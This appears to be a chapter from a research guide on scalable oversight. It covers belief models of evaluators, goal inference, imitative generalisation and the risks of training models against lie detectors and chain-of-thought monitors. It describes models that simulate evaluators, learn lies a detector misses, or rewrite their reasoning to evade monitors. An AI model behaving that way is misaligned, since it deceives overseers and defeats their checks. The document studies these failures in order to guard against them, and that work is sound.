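When a model contains knowledge that its overseer lacks, the overseer needs teaching. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing only against itself. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human knowledge and chose chess positions to illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters studied these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

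This is encouraging for an overseer, because the knowledge came from the network and not from statements it had been trained to produce. But the study involved only four people, all among the best chess players in the world. Chess also provides a way to check whether a student's move is good. The vault's owner could learn a new sign of tampering from the predictor, but would have no such way to check whether the sign was real.

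A language model could do the teaching in conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model should actively help people understand it over many turns. The model would track what the user knows and misunderstands, and choose its explanations accordingly. For example, if a user says they don't know what gravitational waves are, the model should take that into account in later explanations. The user would in turn come to understand the model better.

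*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the result depends on the path the conversation takes, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare with other methods. The model's explanations may also be fluent without reflecting the computation that produced its answers. The proposal is also dangerous because it requires the model to know what its overseer believes and misunderstands. That knowledge is what a model needs for evaluator simulation, and the model could use it to give explanations that satisfy the overseer without being true.

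An overseer can guard against this by testing whether the conversation helps them predict the model's behavior. Before and after the conversation, the overseer predicts what the model will do in cases the two have not discussed, including some where the model's explanation implies it will do something surprising. If the predictions don't improve, the overseer has learned little about the model, however clear the explanation seemed.

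## Correcting feedback that rests on a false picture of the system

While overseers are still learning about a model, it trains on the feedback they can already give. That feedback depends on what they value and on what they believe the model did or will do. If those beliefs are wrong, a model that takes the feedback literally can learn the wrong goal, even when the overseers know exactly what they want.

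Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an early case from 2017 in which researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball and people judged its attempts on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave it positive feedback.

### Two readings of the same score

Suppose, with invented scores, that an evaluator gives 1.0 to a clip of a real grasp, 0.9 to a clip of the hand hovering in front of the ball, and 0 to a miss. Suppose also that the hand can always hover, but 80% of its attempts to grasp succeed and the rest miss. The expected score is then 0.9 for hovering and 0.8 for trying to grasp, so a learner that treats these scores as accurate learns to hover.

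But the 0.9 may reflect the evaluator's belief about whether the hand is holding the ball. If she cares only about whether it is, and thinks this 90% likely, she will give exactly this score. Holding the ball is then worth 1, and the learner should replace her 90% with a better estimate. The model that controls the hand has data on where the hand and the ball are, and its estimate of the chance that the hand is holding the ball is 2%. The clip's corrected score is therefore 0.02, and trying to grasp the ball becomes the better choice.

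This correction works only if the model gives an honest estimate. A model that has learned to simulate the evaluator would report 90%, and the clip would keep its score of 0.9.

The learner also has to know what the evaluator believed, because she might have given the same 0.9 if she had seen that the hand was hovering and liked hovering almost as much as grasping.

### Inferring values from mistaken feedback

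Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, which are high-level properties that the evaluator cares about. A trajectory ξ is everything that happened in one attempt, and λᵢ(ξ) is how strongly feature i is really present in it. If Rᵢ is how much she values that feature, the true value of the trajectory is

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) · Rᵢ.

She doesn't score the trajectory itself, however. She scores what she believes about it after seeing an observation o, such as a video. If εᵢ(o) is how strongly she believes feature i to be present, her feedback is

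F(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) · Rᵢ.

A model of a human's beliefs consists of a list of features, a function λ that gives the real features, a function ε that gives her beliefs about them, and the set of values R that she might have. The learner looks for values R that reproduce all of her feedback when combined with ε, then combines those values with λ.

The gripper case needs two features, holding and hovering. Each pair in the table gives the strength of holding first and hovering second.

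| Clip | What the evaluator believes | What the model estimates | Her score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hover | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.02, 0.98) | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Miss | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The first clip shows that holding is worth 1. The second gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × R = 0.9, where R is the value of hovering, so R = 0 and the corrected score is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. A literal learner assumes that the evaluator knew what the model knew, so it solves 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × R = 0.9 and concludes that hovering is worth about 0.90.

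The answer is sensitive to mistakes about her beliefs. If the learner thought she was 80% sure that the hand was holding the ball, it would infer that hovering is worth 0.5 and correct the score only to 0.51. Lang and Forré assume an exact belief model, or an exact substitute for one, in their theorems and leave an approximate version to future work.

### When the feedback leaves values undetermined

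Even a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to infer what she values. Suppose the hovering clip had fooled her completely, so that she believed (1, 0) and gave it 1.0. She would then never have scored anything she believed to be hovering, so the learner could give hovering any value and still reproduce her feedback.

Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity always has this form. It consists of the changes R′ to the inferred values, among those the belief model allows, that leave every score the same,

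Σ εᵢ(o) · R′ᵢ = 0 for every observation o,

together with their effect on the true value of trajectories, Σ λᵢ(ξ) · R′ᵢ. For the fooled evaluator, adding 1 to the value of hovering is such a change. They call a belief model complete if no such change affects the value of any trajectory. A sufficient condition is that the real features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of beliefs that she holds about some of the observations.

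The evaluator can therefore be wrong about individual clips. If a side camera shows her in one clip that the hand is only hovering, and she scores that clip 0, the learner can infer that hovering is worth 0. It can then correct the first clip's score to 0.02, even though she still misjudges that clip. Lang and Forré give a similar example with a code reviewer who misses a security vulnerability. From these reviews alone, a learner might infer a reward that favours vulnerabilities. Adding one program in which the reviewer notices a vulnerability removes the ambiguity.

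Knowledge about the evaluator's values can also make up for missing feedback. In another of their examples, a child, Alice, rates stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Four well-chosen stories are enough to determine how much she likes each feature. Without the scary story, the learner can't tell from her ratings how much she likes scariness. But if it already knows that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three stories are enough.

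The vault's owner will never recognise a theft that exploits some obscure property of transistors. She doesn't need to if the feature she cares about is "the diamond is gone", because she recognises that feature in clumsy thefts and gives them low scores. But λ must also register the diamond as gone in the theft that nobody can follow, and that requires the same direct translation that the contest entries could not guarantee.

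The approach is worthwhile only if her beliefs are easier to learn than her values. Lang and Forré point out that a belief model could have a single feature, "goodness". Such a model would represent her feedback perfectly, but nobody could write it down without already knowing her values.

### Belief models that are good enough

Nobody has a list of the features in an evaluator's head, so Lang and Forré also prove a result with a weaker requirement. One belief model covers another if, for any values R that the second allows, the first has some values R̂ that give the same feedback on every observation and the same true value to every trajectory:

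Σ ε̂ⱼ(o) · R̂ⱼ = Σ εᵢ(o) · Rᵢ and Σ λ̂ⱼ(ξ) · R̂ⱼ = Σ λᵢ(ξ) · Rᵢ.

The learner's model and the evaluator's can have completely different features. If the learner's model is complete and covers the evaluator's real one, any values that reproduce her feedback also give the right value to every trajectory, so the learner doesn't need to know her real features.

A broader model covers more possibilities but can leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a 2 × 2 grid. The evaluator watches from below, so she can't see how high up either is. She cares about their position relative to each other but not about the orientation of the scene. A learner's model that lists every arrangement separately can still cover the evaluator's model. But it also allows a reward for pressing the button in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing it in the mirror image,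 which would cancel out in her feedback. In this example, the ambiguity disappears if the model requires equal rewards for symmetrical arrangements and the learner knows that only pressing can earn a reward.

All of this is proven mathematically, but Lang and Forré's proposal for finding a covering model in practice is untested. They show that covering holds if a single linear map can translate the learner's features into the evaluator's, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. Language models seem to represent many human concepts linearly in their activations, so the activations of a very capable model could serve as the learner's features. The developers would need two versions of these activations, one representing what happened and one representing what the evaluator believes happened. They would train a linear probe to predict her scores from the second version, then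 apply it to the first to get corrected scores.

Lang and Forré suggest three ways to get the version that represents her beliefs:

- show the model only what the evaluator saw;
- prompt the model to think about its input as a typical human evaluator would, or fine-tune it to do so;
- use an earlier training checkpoint, which may be weak enough to have the same blind spots.

Showing the model only what the evaluator saw is the most plausible option, but it works only when her mistakes come entirely from missing information. In the gripper case, developers would train the probe on activations from the video, then apply it to activations from a full record of the hand's and the ball's positions. The prompt is meant to make the model simulate the evaluator, and it has to change the model's activations as well as its answers. Lang and Forré doubt that it would do so reliably, since probes can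 sometimes detect the truth in a model that is stating a falsehood. They call this step the most speculative part of the proposal.

The proposal also works best if people give numerical scores. Evaluators more often compare two answers, which reveals their scores only up to a constant. Lang and Forré's guarantee would still hold if the feature strengths always added up to the same total, but activations typically don't have this property.

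### Objectives written for an imagined agent

Someone who specifies an objective in advance can also be wrong about what the system will do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot finds poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, and using them would satisfy the request as stated. But the user wants good leaves and didn't think to say so.

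The user also offers a plan: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, get the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The plan is useless as an instruction, but it contains information about what the user wants. Asking "Is that all you need?" would not reveal as much, because people leave out conditions they can't imagine failing, such as that the tea should contain water.

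The algorithm in *Goal Alignment* works as follows:

1. Simulate the plan in the user's model of the robot, in which it can climb. The result is a list of conditions that would hold at the end, including tea, good leaves and a used ladder. The user's real goal must be some subset of this list.
2. If the robot can achieve the whole list in its own way, do that and ask nothing.
3. Otherwise, estimate how likely each condition is to be part of the goal, and ask first about those whose answers seem most likely to settle whether the robot can satisfy the user.
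4. Stop when the robot has a plan that achieves every condition the user has confirmed and every one it hasn't asked about, or when it can't achieve what the user has confirmed.

The probability that condition f belongs to the goal is proportional to

exp(−β · |C(plan) − C(f)|),

where C(plan) is the number of steps in the user's plan, C(f) is the smallest number of steps that would achieve the stated goal and f in the user's model, and β is how consistently the user picks efficient plans. The tea plan has five steps. Suppose that making tea with any leaves takes two, so that requiring water still takes two but requiring good leaves takes five. With β = 1, good leaves get a weight of 1 and water gets exp(−3), or 0.05. Nobody would bother with a ladder just to make sure that the tea contained water.

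Using the ladder also gets a high weight, because it explains the extra steps just as well. The robot therefore has to ask whether the ladder matters. If it doesn't, the robot can get the good leaves some other way. In ten runs of this example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average, although the question about the ladder would have been enough.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. They removed one condition from each goal to make the request incomplete. The last column of the table shows how many questions the robot would need if it asked about every condition on the list.

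| Domain | Solved without questions | Average questions in the rest | Questions if it asked about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 2.6–7.3 | 3–8 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14 | 24 and 25 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 9.8–10.8 | 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |

The robot didn't need to ask any questions in 13 of the 25 problems because it could achieve everything the user's plan would have achieved. When it couldn't, it often had to ask about most of the list. The users were simulated and always answered correctly. The researchers created the users' models by deleting some of the requirements and side effects of actions, so the users could overestimate what the robot could do but never underestimate it.

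### When no reward function is right

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to users who specify a reward function. In its example, an agent can press one of two switches, after which it can't act again. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches. Any reward function she thinks is right makes the agent press the switch she believes is safe, which leads to the unsafe state. A reward function that would make it press the other switch looks wrong to her.

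This example proves that there may be no single reward function that is right in both the user's model and the robot's. The result depends on attaching rewards to actions, since a reward for reaching the safe state would work in both models. But it shows why a robot can't always solve the problem by guessing the user's "true" reward. Her expectation that the agent will reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one still carries over from her model to the real one.

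Mechergui and Sreedharan define an expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits a set of states. Let x(s) be how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less. The expectation x(s) = 0 requires the agent to avoid s, and x(s) > 0 requires it to visit s at some point. A reward function is misspecified if the user thinks it will meet her expectations, but some policy that is optimal under it in the agent's real environment fails to meet them.

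The algorithm uses linear programs to infer the expectations from the reward. In the user's model, a state that any optimal policy visits can't be one she wants the robot to avoid, so the states that no optimal policy visits are the candidates for avoidance. The states that every optimal policy visits are the candidates for goals. The robot then looks for a policy in its own model that avoids every state in the first group and visits every state in the second. If there isn't one, it asks questions such as "Do I need to avoid this one?" about the states that cause the conflict, and tries again.

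In tests on grid worlds of 9 to 144 squares, the algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the task. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as evidence about a true one, violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations. The new algorithm had an advantage in this comparison because the older method can't ask questions. An earlier method that does ask questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

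Mechergui and Sreedharan guarantee that their algorithm never chooses a policy that violates the user's expectations, but only if the robot knows the user's model and how she expects the robot to plan. If the robot wrongly assumed that the user understood the switches, it would conclude from her reward that she might want the unsafe state, find that it could easily get there, and press the wrong switch without asking anything. A robot that asks few questions may therefore understand its user well or be badly wrong about what she believes.

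### Giving the evaluator the missing knowledge

Another approach is to improve the evaluator's judgment before asking for feedback. Christiano proposed a method for this called imitative generalisation, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) gives a simplified explanation of it. The method searches for background knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict known cases. People then use that knowledge to judge new cases.

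In Barnes's example, the task is to identify dog breeds in photos, but the people available to label the photos don't know the breeds. They have a labelled collection in which every husky is on snow, and an unlabelled one in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the labelled photos may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photo mean "husky". This rule works when huskies are on snow but fails when they are on grass.

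Imitative generalisation instead searches for a text z that explains how to label the photos. The best text is the one that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the text, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that they give the correct label yᵢ to photo xᵢ when they use it. By Bayes' rule, this is the text that people should consider most probable after seeing all the labelled photos.

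Suppose, using invented figures, that people give the rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and the white-pixel rule a 1 in a million chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −13.8, so if both rules predict the labels equally well, the dog description scores 6.9 higher.

The search needs far more judgments than people can provide, so other models learn to imitate them and are retrained as the search reaches new texts. People then use the best text to label a sample of the new photos, and a final model is trained on those labels. Each model is used only on the kind of cases it was trained on. Generalizing from snow to grass depends on people's judgment about what a word like "husky" refers to.

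The final model still predicts what a person would say, but that person has access to what the search found. The more of the model's knowledge the text contains, the less harm evaluator simulation does. In the gripper case, the text might explain that a hand in front of the ball can look as if it is holding the ball, and that the evaluator should check whether the ball moves with the hand. She might then score the hovering clip near 0 without any correction.

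The main obstacle is finding a form for z that can hold everything a network could learn, that people can understand and that a computer can search efficiently. Text is hard to search because it has no gradient to show which small changes would improve it. Text also conveys some kinds of knowledge poorly. For example, people learn to recognise dogs more easily from pictures than from descriptions.

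A poor description can also score lower than a bad rule. If the white-pixel rule led people to give the correct labels 8% more probability per photo, 100 photos would add 100 × ln 1.08, or 7.7, to its score, more than the 6.9 it loses for being less plausible.

Barnes also considers making z a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect. A blind person could then label photos using the network's detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats, without working through the pixels. But someone has to check that the notes are right. A snow detector described in the notes as a "husky detector" would do just as well on the labelled photos. People might find that description implausible if they saw that ears and coats had no effect on the detector's output, but they would have to understand the network well enough to notice.

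There may also be too much in z for anyone to read, in which case people would need trustworthy AI assistants to find the relevant parts. Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

### What each approach has to know

The three approaches require different knowledge about the overseer and the system, and they fail in different ways when that knowledge is wrong.

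| Approach | About the overseer | About the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human belief models | What she believed about everything she scored, or a model that covers those beliefs | What really happened, in terms of features that translate into hers | The learner mistakes one of her beliefs for a value |
| Goal and expectation alignment | What she thinks the agent can do, and how she expects it to plan | What its actions really lead to | The agent doesn't realise that it needs to ask |
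| Imitative generalisation | Which explanations she finds plausible, and how she judges cases with their help | Its knowledge, in a form that she can use | Her labels leave out whatever she couldn't understand |

Imitative generalisation is the most demanding approach because it has to make the model's knowledge understandable to people, but it doesn't need a separate theory of the overseer's mistakes. Human belief models and expectation alignment can work even if the overseer stays mistaken, as long as someone else knows what the mistake is.

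The simplest way to find out what a score reflects is often to ask the evaluator. When she scores a clip, she could also estimate the probability that the hand is holding the ball. If she answered 90% for the hovering clip, that would show that her score reflected a mistaken belief rather than a liking for hovering. Such questions help only with features the developers have thought of, and her answers about her own beliefs may also be unreliable.

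## Using recovered beliefs and goals in training

In the gripper example, the corrected score depended on the model's estimate of whether the hand was holding the ball. When an overseer uses recovered beliefs this way, the elicitation method influences what the model learns. The model may then change in ways that make the method less accurate, and this risk grows as training relies more on the method.

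Developers can use a recovered belief or goal to find faults in the training data, choose between training runs, repair individual labels, or reward the model based on the elicitation method's readings. These uses go from least to most pressure on the method. Looking for faulty data puts almost no pressure on it, because people can check the data themselves. Choosing one of ten finished models by its readings can pass at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information about the method into the final model. Repairing 60,000 binary labels can pass on up to 60,000 bits. A reward can pass on even more, because the model gets a new reading for every answer it tries.

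### Finding faults in training data

Descriptions of activations helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find the faulty training examples that probably made early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English prompts in Russian. In these examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

The researchers examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions persistently named the language of the eventual answer, long before the model began writing in it. They almost never named other foreign languages, so the verbalizer wasn't just prone to mentioning foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native English speaker and had become fixated on their "real" first language.

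The prompts gave little reason for such a persistent belief, so the researchers suspected the training data. Guessing the writer's native language is the right thing to do on the faulty examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that one English prompt in 1,000 has an untranslated Russian answer, and that a certain phrase is 500 times as common in those prompts as in the others. When the phrase appears, the odds of a Russian answer rise from 1:999 to 500:999, so a model trained on this data should expect a Russian answer about a third of the time.

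The developers learned from the recovered belief that the model was following a rule its training data supported, so the remedy was to repair the data. Without that information, they would probably have penalised answers in the wrong language, because the model seemed to lose track of which language it was writing. A penalty might have stopped the Russian answers but left the model guessing its users' nationality, which could have affected its answers in less visible ways.

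The method can be unreliable and still be useful here. If the descriptions had been wrong, the researchers would have searched the data, found nothing and lost some time. Finding the faulty examples supports their explanation, though retraining without them would test it better. Developers should judge the repair by which language the model answers in. If they instead kept editing the data until the descriptions no longer mentioned Russian, they would be optimising against the method.

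### Choosing between training runs

Developers who train several models can use an elicitation method to decide which one to keep. Suppose a lie detector passes 95% of honest models and 10% of deceptive ones (the figures are invented). If half of the developers' training recipes produce honest models, 90% of the models that pass are honest. If only one recipe in 100 does, 9% of the models that pass are honest.

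Trying more recipes doesn't change these percentages if each attempt is independent, but it makes it likely that at least one model will pass. Developers whose recipes all produce deceptive models have an 88% chance of getting at least one past the detector in 20 attempts. Just over half of the models pass when half of the recipes are good, but only 11% pass when one in 100 is. A long series of failures therefore suggests that good recipes are rare, and a pass after such a series gives little assurance that the model isn't deceptive.

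The attempts stop being independent when developers study each failure and adjust the next recipe to get a better reading. They may then find recipes that produce honest models, or recipes whose deceptive models the detector tends to miss.

OpenAI has described checks of this kind. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block a run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates during training how easily monitors can detect a model's unsafe behaviour, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Goodfire, an outside interpretability company, will analyse model internals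 at OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a detector influences the labels. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the background facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

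The experiment assumes two groups of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer the deceptive answer when they don't notice the deception, while expensive ones always notice it. The expensive labellers label 5% of the examples, which the researchers use to train a linear probe on a model's activations. The probe then screens the remaining examples, and the expensive labellers review any answer it flags.

In practice, Cundy and Gleave simulated all the labellers with a fixed rule. A truthful answer is worth 1, a lie that the probe misses is worth 2, and a lie that it catches is worth −1. The probability that the label favours the truthful answer is

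exp(R_truth) / (exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)),

so the label favours a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time. They used these labels to train small Llama models, mostly one with 8 billion parameters, in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs of answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) first trains a reward model on the labels. The language model then writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. With DPO the detector only repairs labels, whereas with GRPO it also shapes a reward for the model's own answers.

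The table shows three of the trained models. The detector's catch rate is the share of lies it flagged during labelling.

| Algorithm | Detector's catch rate | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% of the model's answers when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. The detector used in training missed nearly all of these deceptive answers. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

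Regularisation also affected how often the model lied. GRPO maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference model, which in this case was fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a large β brought the rate of lying close to zero, while with β below 0.05 about 90% of the answers were lies that the detector missed. β made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and no significant difference when the model was trained with DPO.

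In this experiment, raising the share of lies the detector caught from 68% to 91% only increased the share of truthful answers it wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 1%. Cundy and Gleave recommend a catch rate above 90%, an algorithm that doesn't explore, strong regularisation towards a trusted model, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

It is uncertain whether the 90% figure would be safe for a much larger model. Detectors tend to improve with model size, but a more capable reward model may also learn more from the few lies that get past the detector. GRPO with a stronger reward model generally produced more lying at the same catch rate. Developers of reasoning models also use smaller and smaller values of β. The experiment used one dataset, ignored how useful the answers were, and started from models that other training had already made honest. It also needs expensive labellers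 who recognise every lie, and no such labellers exist for the most sophisticated thefts from the vault.

### Why optimisation breaks a measurement

A detector's catch rate is measured on a particular set of lies, and training changes which lies the model tells. On Cundy and Gleave's scale, honesty earns 1, a lie the detector misses earns 2, and a lie it catches earns −1. If the detector caught 70% of lies told at random, a model telling them would earn 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 on average, well below what honesty earns. But a model that told only lies the detector misses would earn 2, twice as much as an honest model, and the same detector's catch rate on it would be zero.

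Rewarding a model for its readings is subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A reading can improve because the model has become more honest or because it now tells lies that the method is bad at detecting, and the reward for the reading is the same either way. The result depends on which change training reaches first and which earns more reward overall. Readings can also change without being rewarded, as when training an observer made the assistant it shared weights with easier to monitor.

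### Training on a signal or keeping it for validation

Some researchers think developers should use a signal that reveals deception only to check finished models, never for training. Others think that would waste one of the few tools that could make models more honest.

The best argument for training on the signal is that leaving the detector out of training doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Without a detector, the cheap labellers in Cundy and Gleave's experiment would favour the lie 73% of the time. Developers who used the detector only for validation would train a model on these labels, discover that it lies, and have only the same labels to train its replacement. When Cundy and Gleave added a detector that caught 95% of lies to the labelling process, the resulting model lied in only 8% of its answers. Expensive labels are scarce, and the detector helps developers use them on the answers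 most likely to need them.

The case for using a detector only for validation is that passing it remains evidence of honesty. In the earlier example, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is honest by 9.5, but if developers train against the detector until every model passes, a pass no longer distinguishes honest models from deceptive ones. Validation also lets developers find out when a recipe has failed, whereas training against the detector can hide the failure and leave a model that is harder to catch. Cundy and Gleave cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, and the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

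Advocates of training against a detector can reply that using it for validation also selects models for passing, only more slowly, and that developers who see a reading improve can't always tell whether they have fixed the problem or hidden it. This is a good objection to trying one training recipe after another until a model passes. But it applies more strongly to training against the detector, which adjusts the model to it thousands of times instead of a few.

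The disagreement over training with a lie detector depends largely on whether developers have another way to discover lies. If careful people can check a random sample of answers, they will notice when training has gone wrong, and using a good detector to help label the training data can be worth the risk. If nobody can check the answers, the detector may provide the only evidence of deception, and training on it could destroy that evidence. Keeping a second detector for validation helps only if it makes different mistakes from the one used in training.

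### Keeping graders away from written reasoning

A model's chain of thought raises the same problem, since overseers read it to find out what the model intends. If a grader also reads it during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a high score. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a post from OpenAI, describes this as one of the clearest risks to monitoring.

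In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reported that the accompanying guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Developers can still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, but graders have to identify these attempts from the model's actions.

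The rule has proved hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that graders had seen the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training. The reviewer examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with its analysis.

Blind graders also remove only one source of pressure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains, and that better base models can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more capable, although it bases this on measures of those two abilities, which are imperfect substitutes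 for monitorability.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to reward a model's reasoning without using a monitor. The reasoning is rewarded for having high mutual information with the model's output, which means that reading it should make the output easier to predict. For example, if an answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the mutual information is one bit when the reasoning settles the answer and zero when it leaves the chances equal.

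The researchers tested this on three model organisms whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case through training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method is promising because its reward contains no detector for the model to learn to evade. But reasoning can predict an answer without explaining why the model chose it. The model that answered "42" to a request for an odd number could have written "I'll say 42", which fully predicts the answer but doesn't mention the reward.

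### Training under labelled levels of oversight

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, published in August 2026, tries to use a model's latent knowledge without reading it. The method trains the model on prompts that describe the evaluator, then asks for behaviour that would suit a better evaluator. The researchers argue that it is easier to describe the flaws in feedback accurately than to give flawless feedback.

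In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers. Each answer reflected one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the prompt named the position. At test time, the prompt asked for an "unbiased" evaluator, a label that never appeared in training. The researchers compared this method with training on the same answers without labels, and with training on the same answers with shuffled labels that no longer matched them.

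An AI judge rated 64.8% of the model's paired answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones, so the labels helped only when they were correct. But the original model scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the method prevented a little under half of the damage from the slanted answers. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training answers, which may have affected the scores.

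In the second experiment, on sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B had to tell a user whether their answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned s, the evaluator's "suggestibility". In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage. At test time, the prompt gave a suggestibility of 0%, lower than any in training.

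Over nine runs, the average rate of false agreement was 21.6% with labels, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Average accuracy rose from 51.5% without labels to 73.8% with them. But the method worked well in only six of the runs and failed in the other three.

The comparison also favours the method. Correcting the user earns more than agreeing when s is below 1, which was true in half of the training cases. The labelled model could learn that rule and extend it to 0%. Without the label, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so training did not teach the model to prefer either.

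The method works only if the model represents the relevant fact, such as whether the sum is right, can predict what an unfamiliar evaluator would approve of, and uses the description of that evaluator when it answers. The researchers acknowledge an objection to a similar contest entry, that a model may ignore a label that matches no real evaluator. They expect models to give even hypothetical labels some weight but are unsure. In the vault example, every evaluator available for training would miss the most sophisticated thefts, so a label describing an evaluator who misses nothing would require the model to go beyond anything that training had rewarded. Neither experiment tests such a case, because the researchers could recognise a good answer in both.

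### Deciding which use is defensible

Of the uses that could solve their problem, developers should choose the one that puts the least pressure on the method. Uses lower in the table require more evidence, and the method must also meet the standards in every row above.

| Use | Evidence needed beforehand | Signs that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in data | The method's leads are right often enough to repay the search, and people can check the data | Searches keep finding no examples that match the readings |
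| Choosing between runs | The method separates models with the belief or goal from matched models without it, at a known false-alarm rate | Most runs fail, or readings improve from run to run while an independent method shows no change |
| Repairing labels | The method catches over 90% of errors in answers like those it will screen, and people review what it flags | Careful checks of unflagged answers find more errors than the catch rate implies |
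| Rewarding the model | The method stays accurate on small models trained against it, and a detector with different weaknesses takes no part in training | The separate detector or a human check finds lies that the training detector missed |

The 90% figure comes from Cundy and Gleave's small models, so developers should treat it as a minimum. They should also measure it again on the trained model's own answers, which may differ from those in the original dataset.

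Randomly checking answers that the detector passed is the most direct way to notice lies it misses. If 1% of these answers were lies, a careful check of 300 would find none only about 5% of the time, so finding none is fair evidence that the rate is below 1%. If nobody can tell whether an answer is a lie, this check won't work, and developers should go no further down the table than using the method to choose between runs.

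The distribution of detector scores can also be a warning sign. Almost all the answers from the deceptive GRPO model scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave found that answers became less varied and less fluent as they weakened the regularisation, so a sudden loss of variety is another reason to look closely.

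When one of these signs appears, the developers should return to a version from before the detector influenced training, because the model keeps what it has already learned even if the detector is removed. They should also stop counting a pass from that detector as evidence that the later versions are honest.
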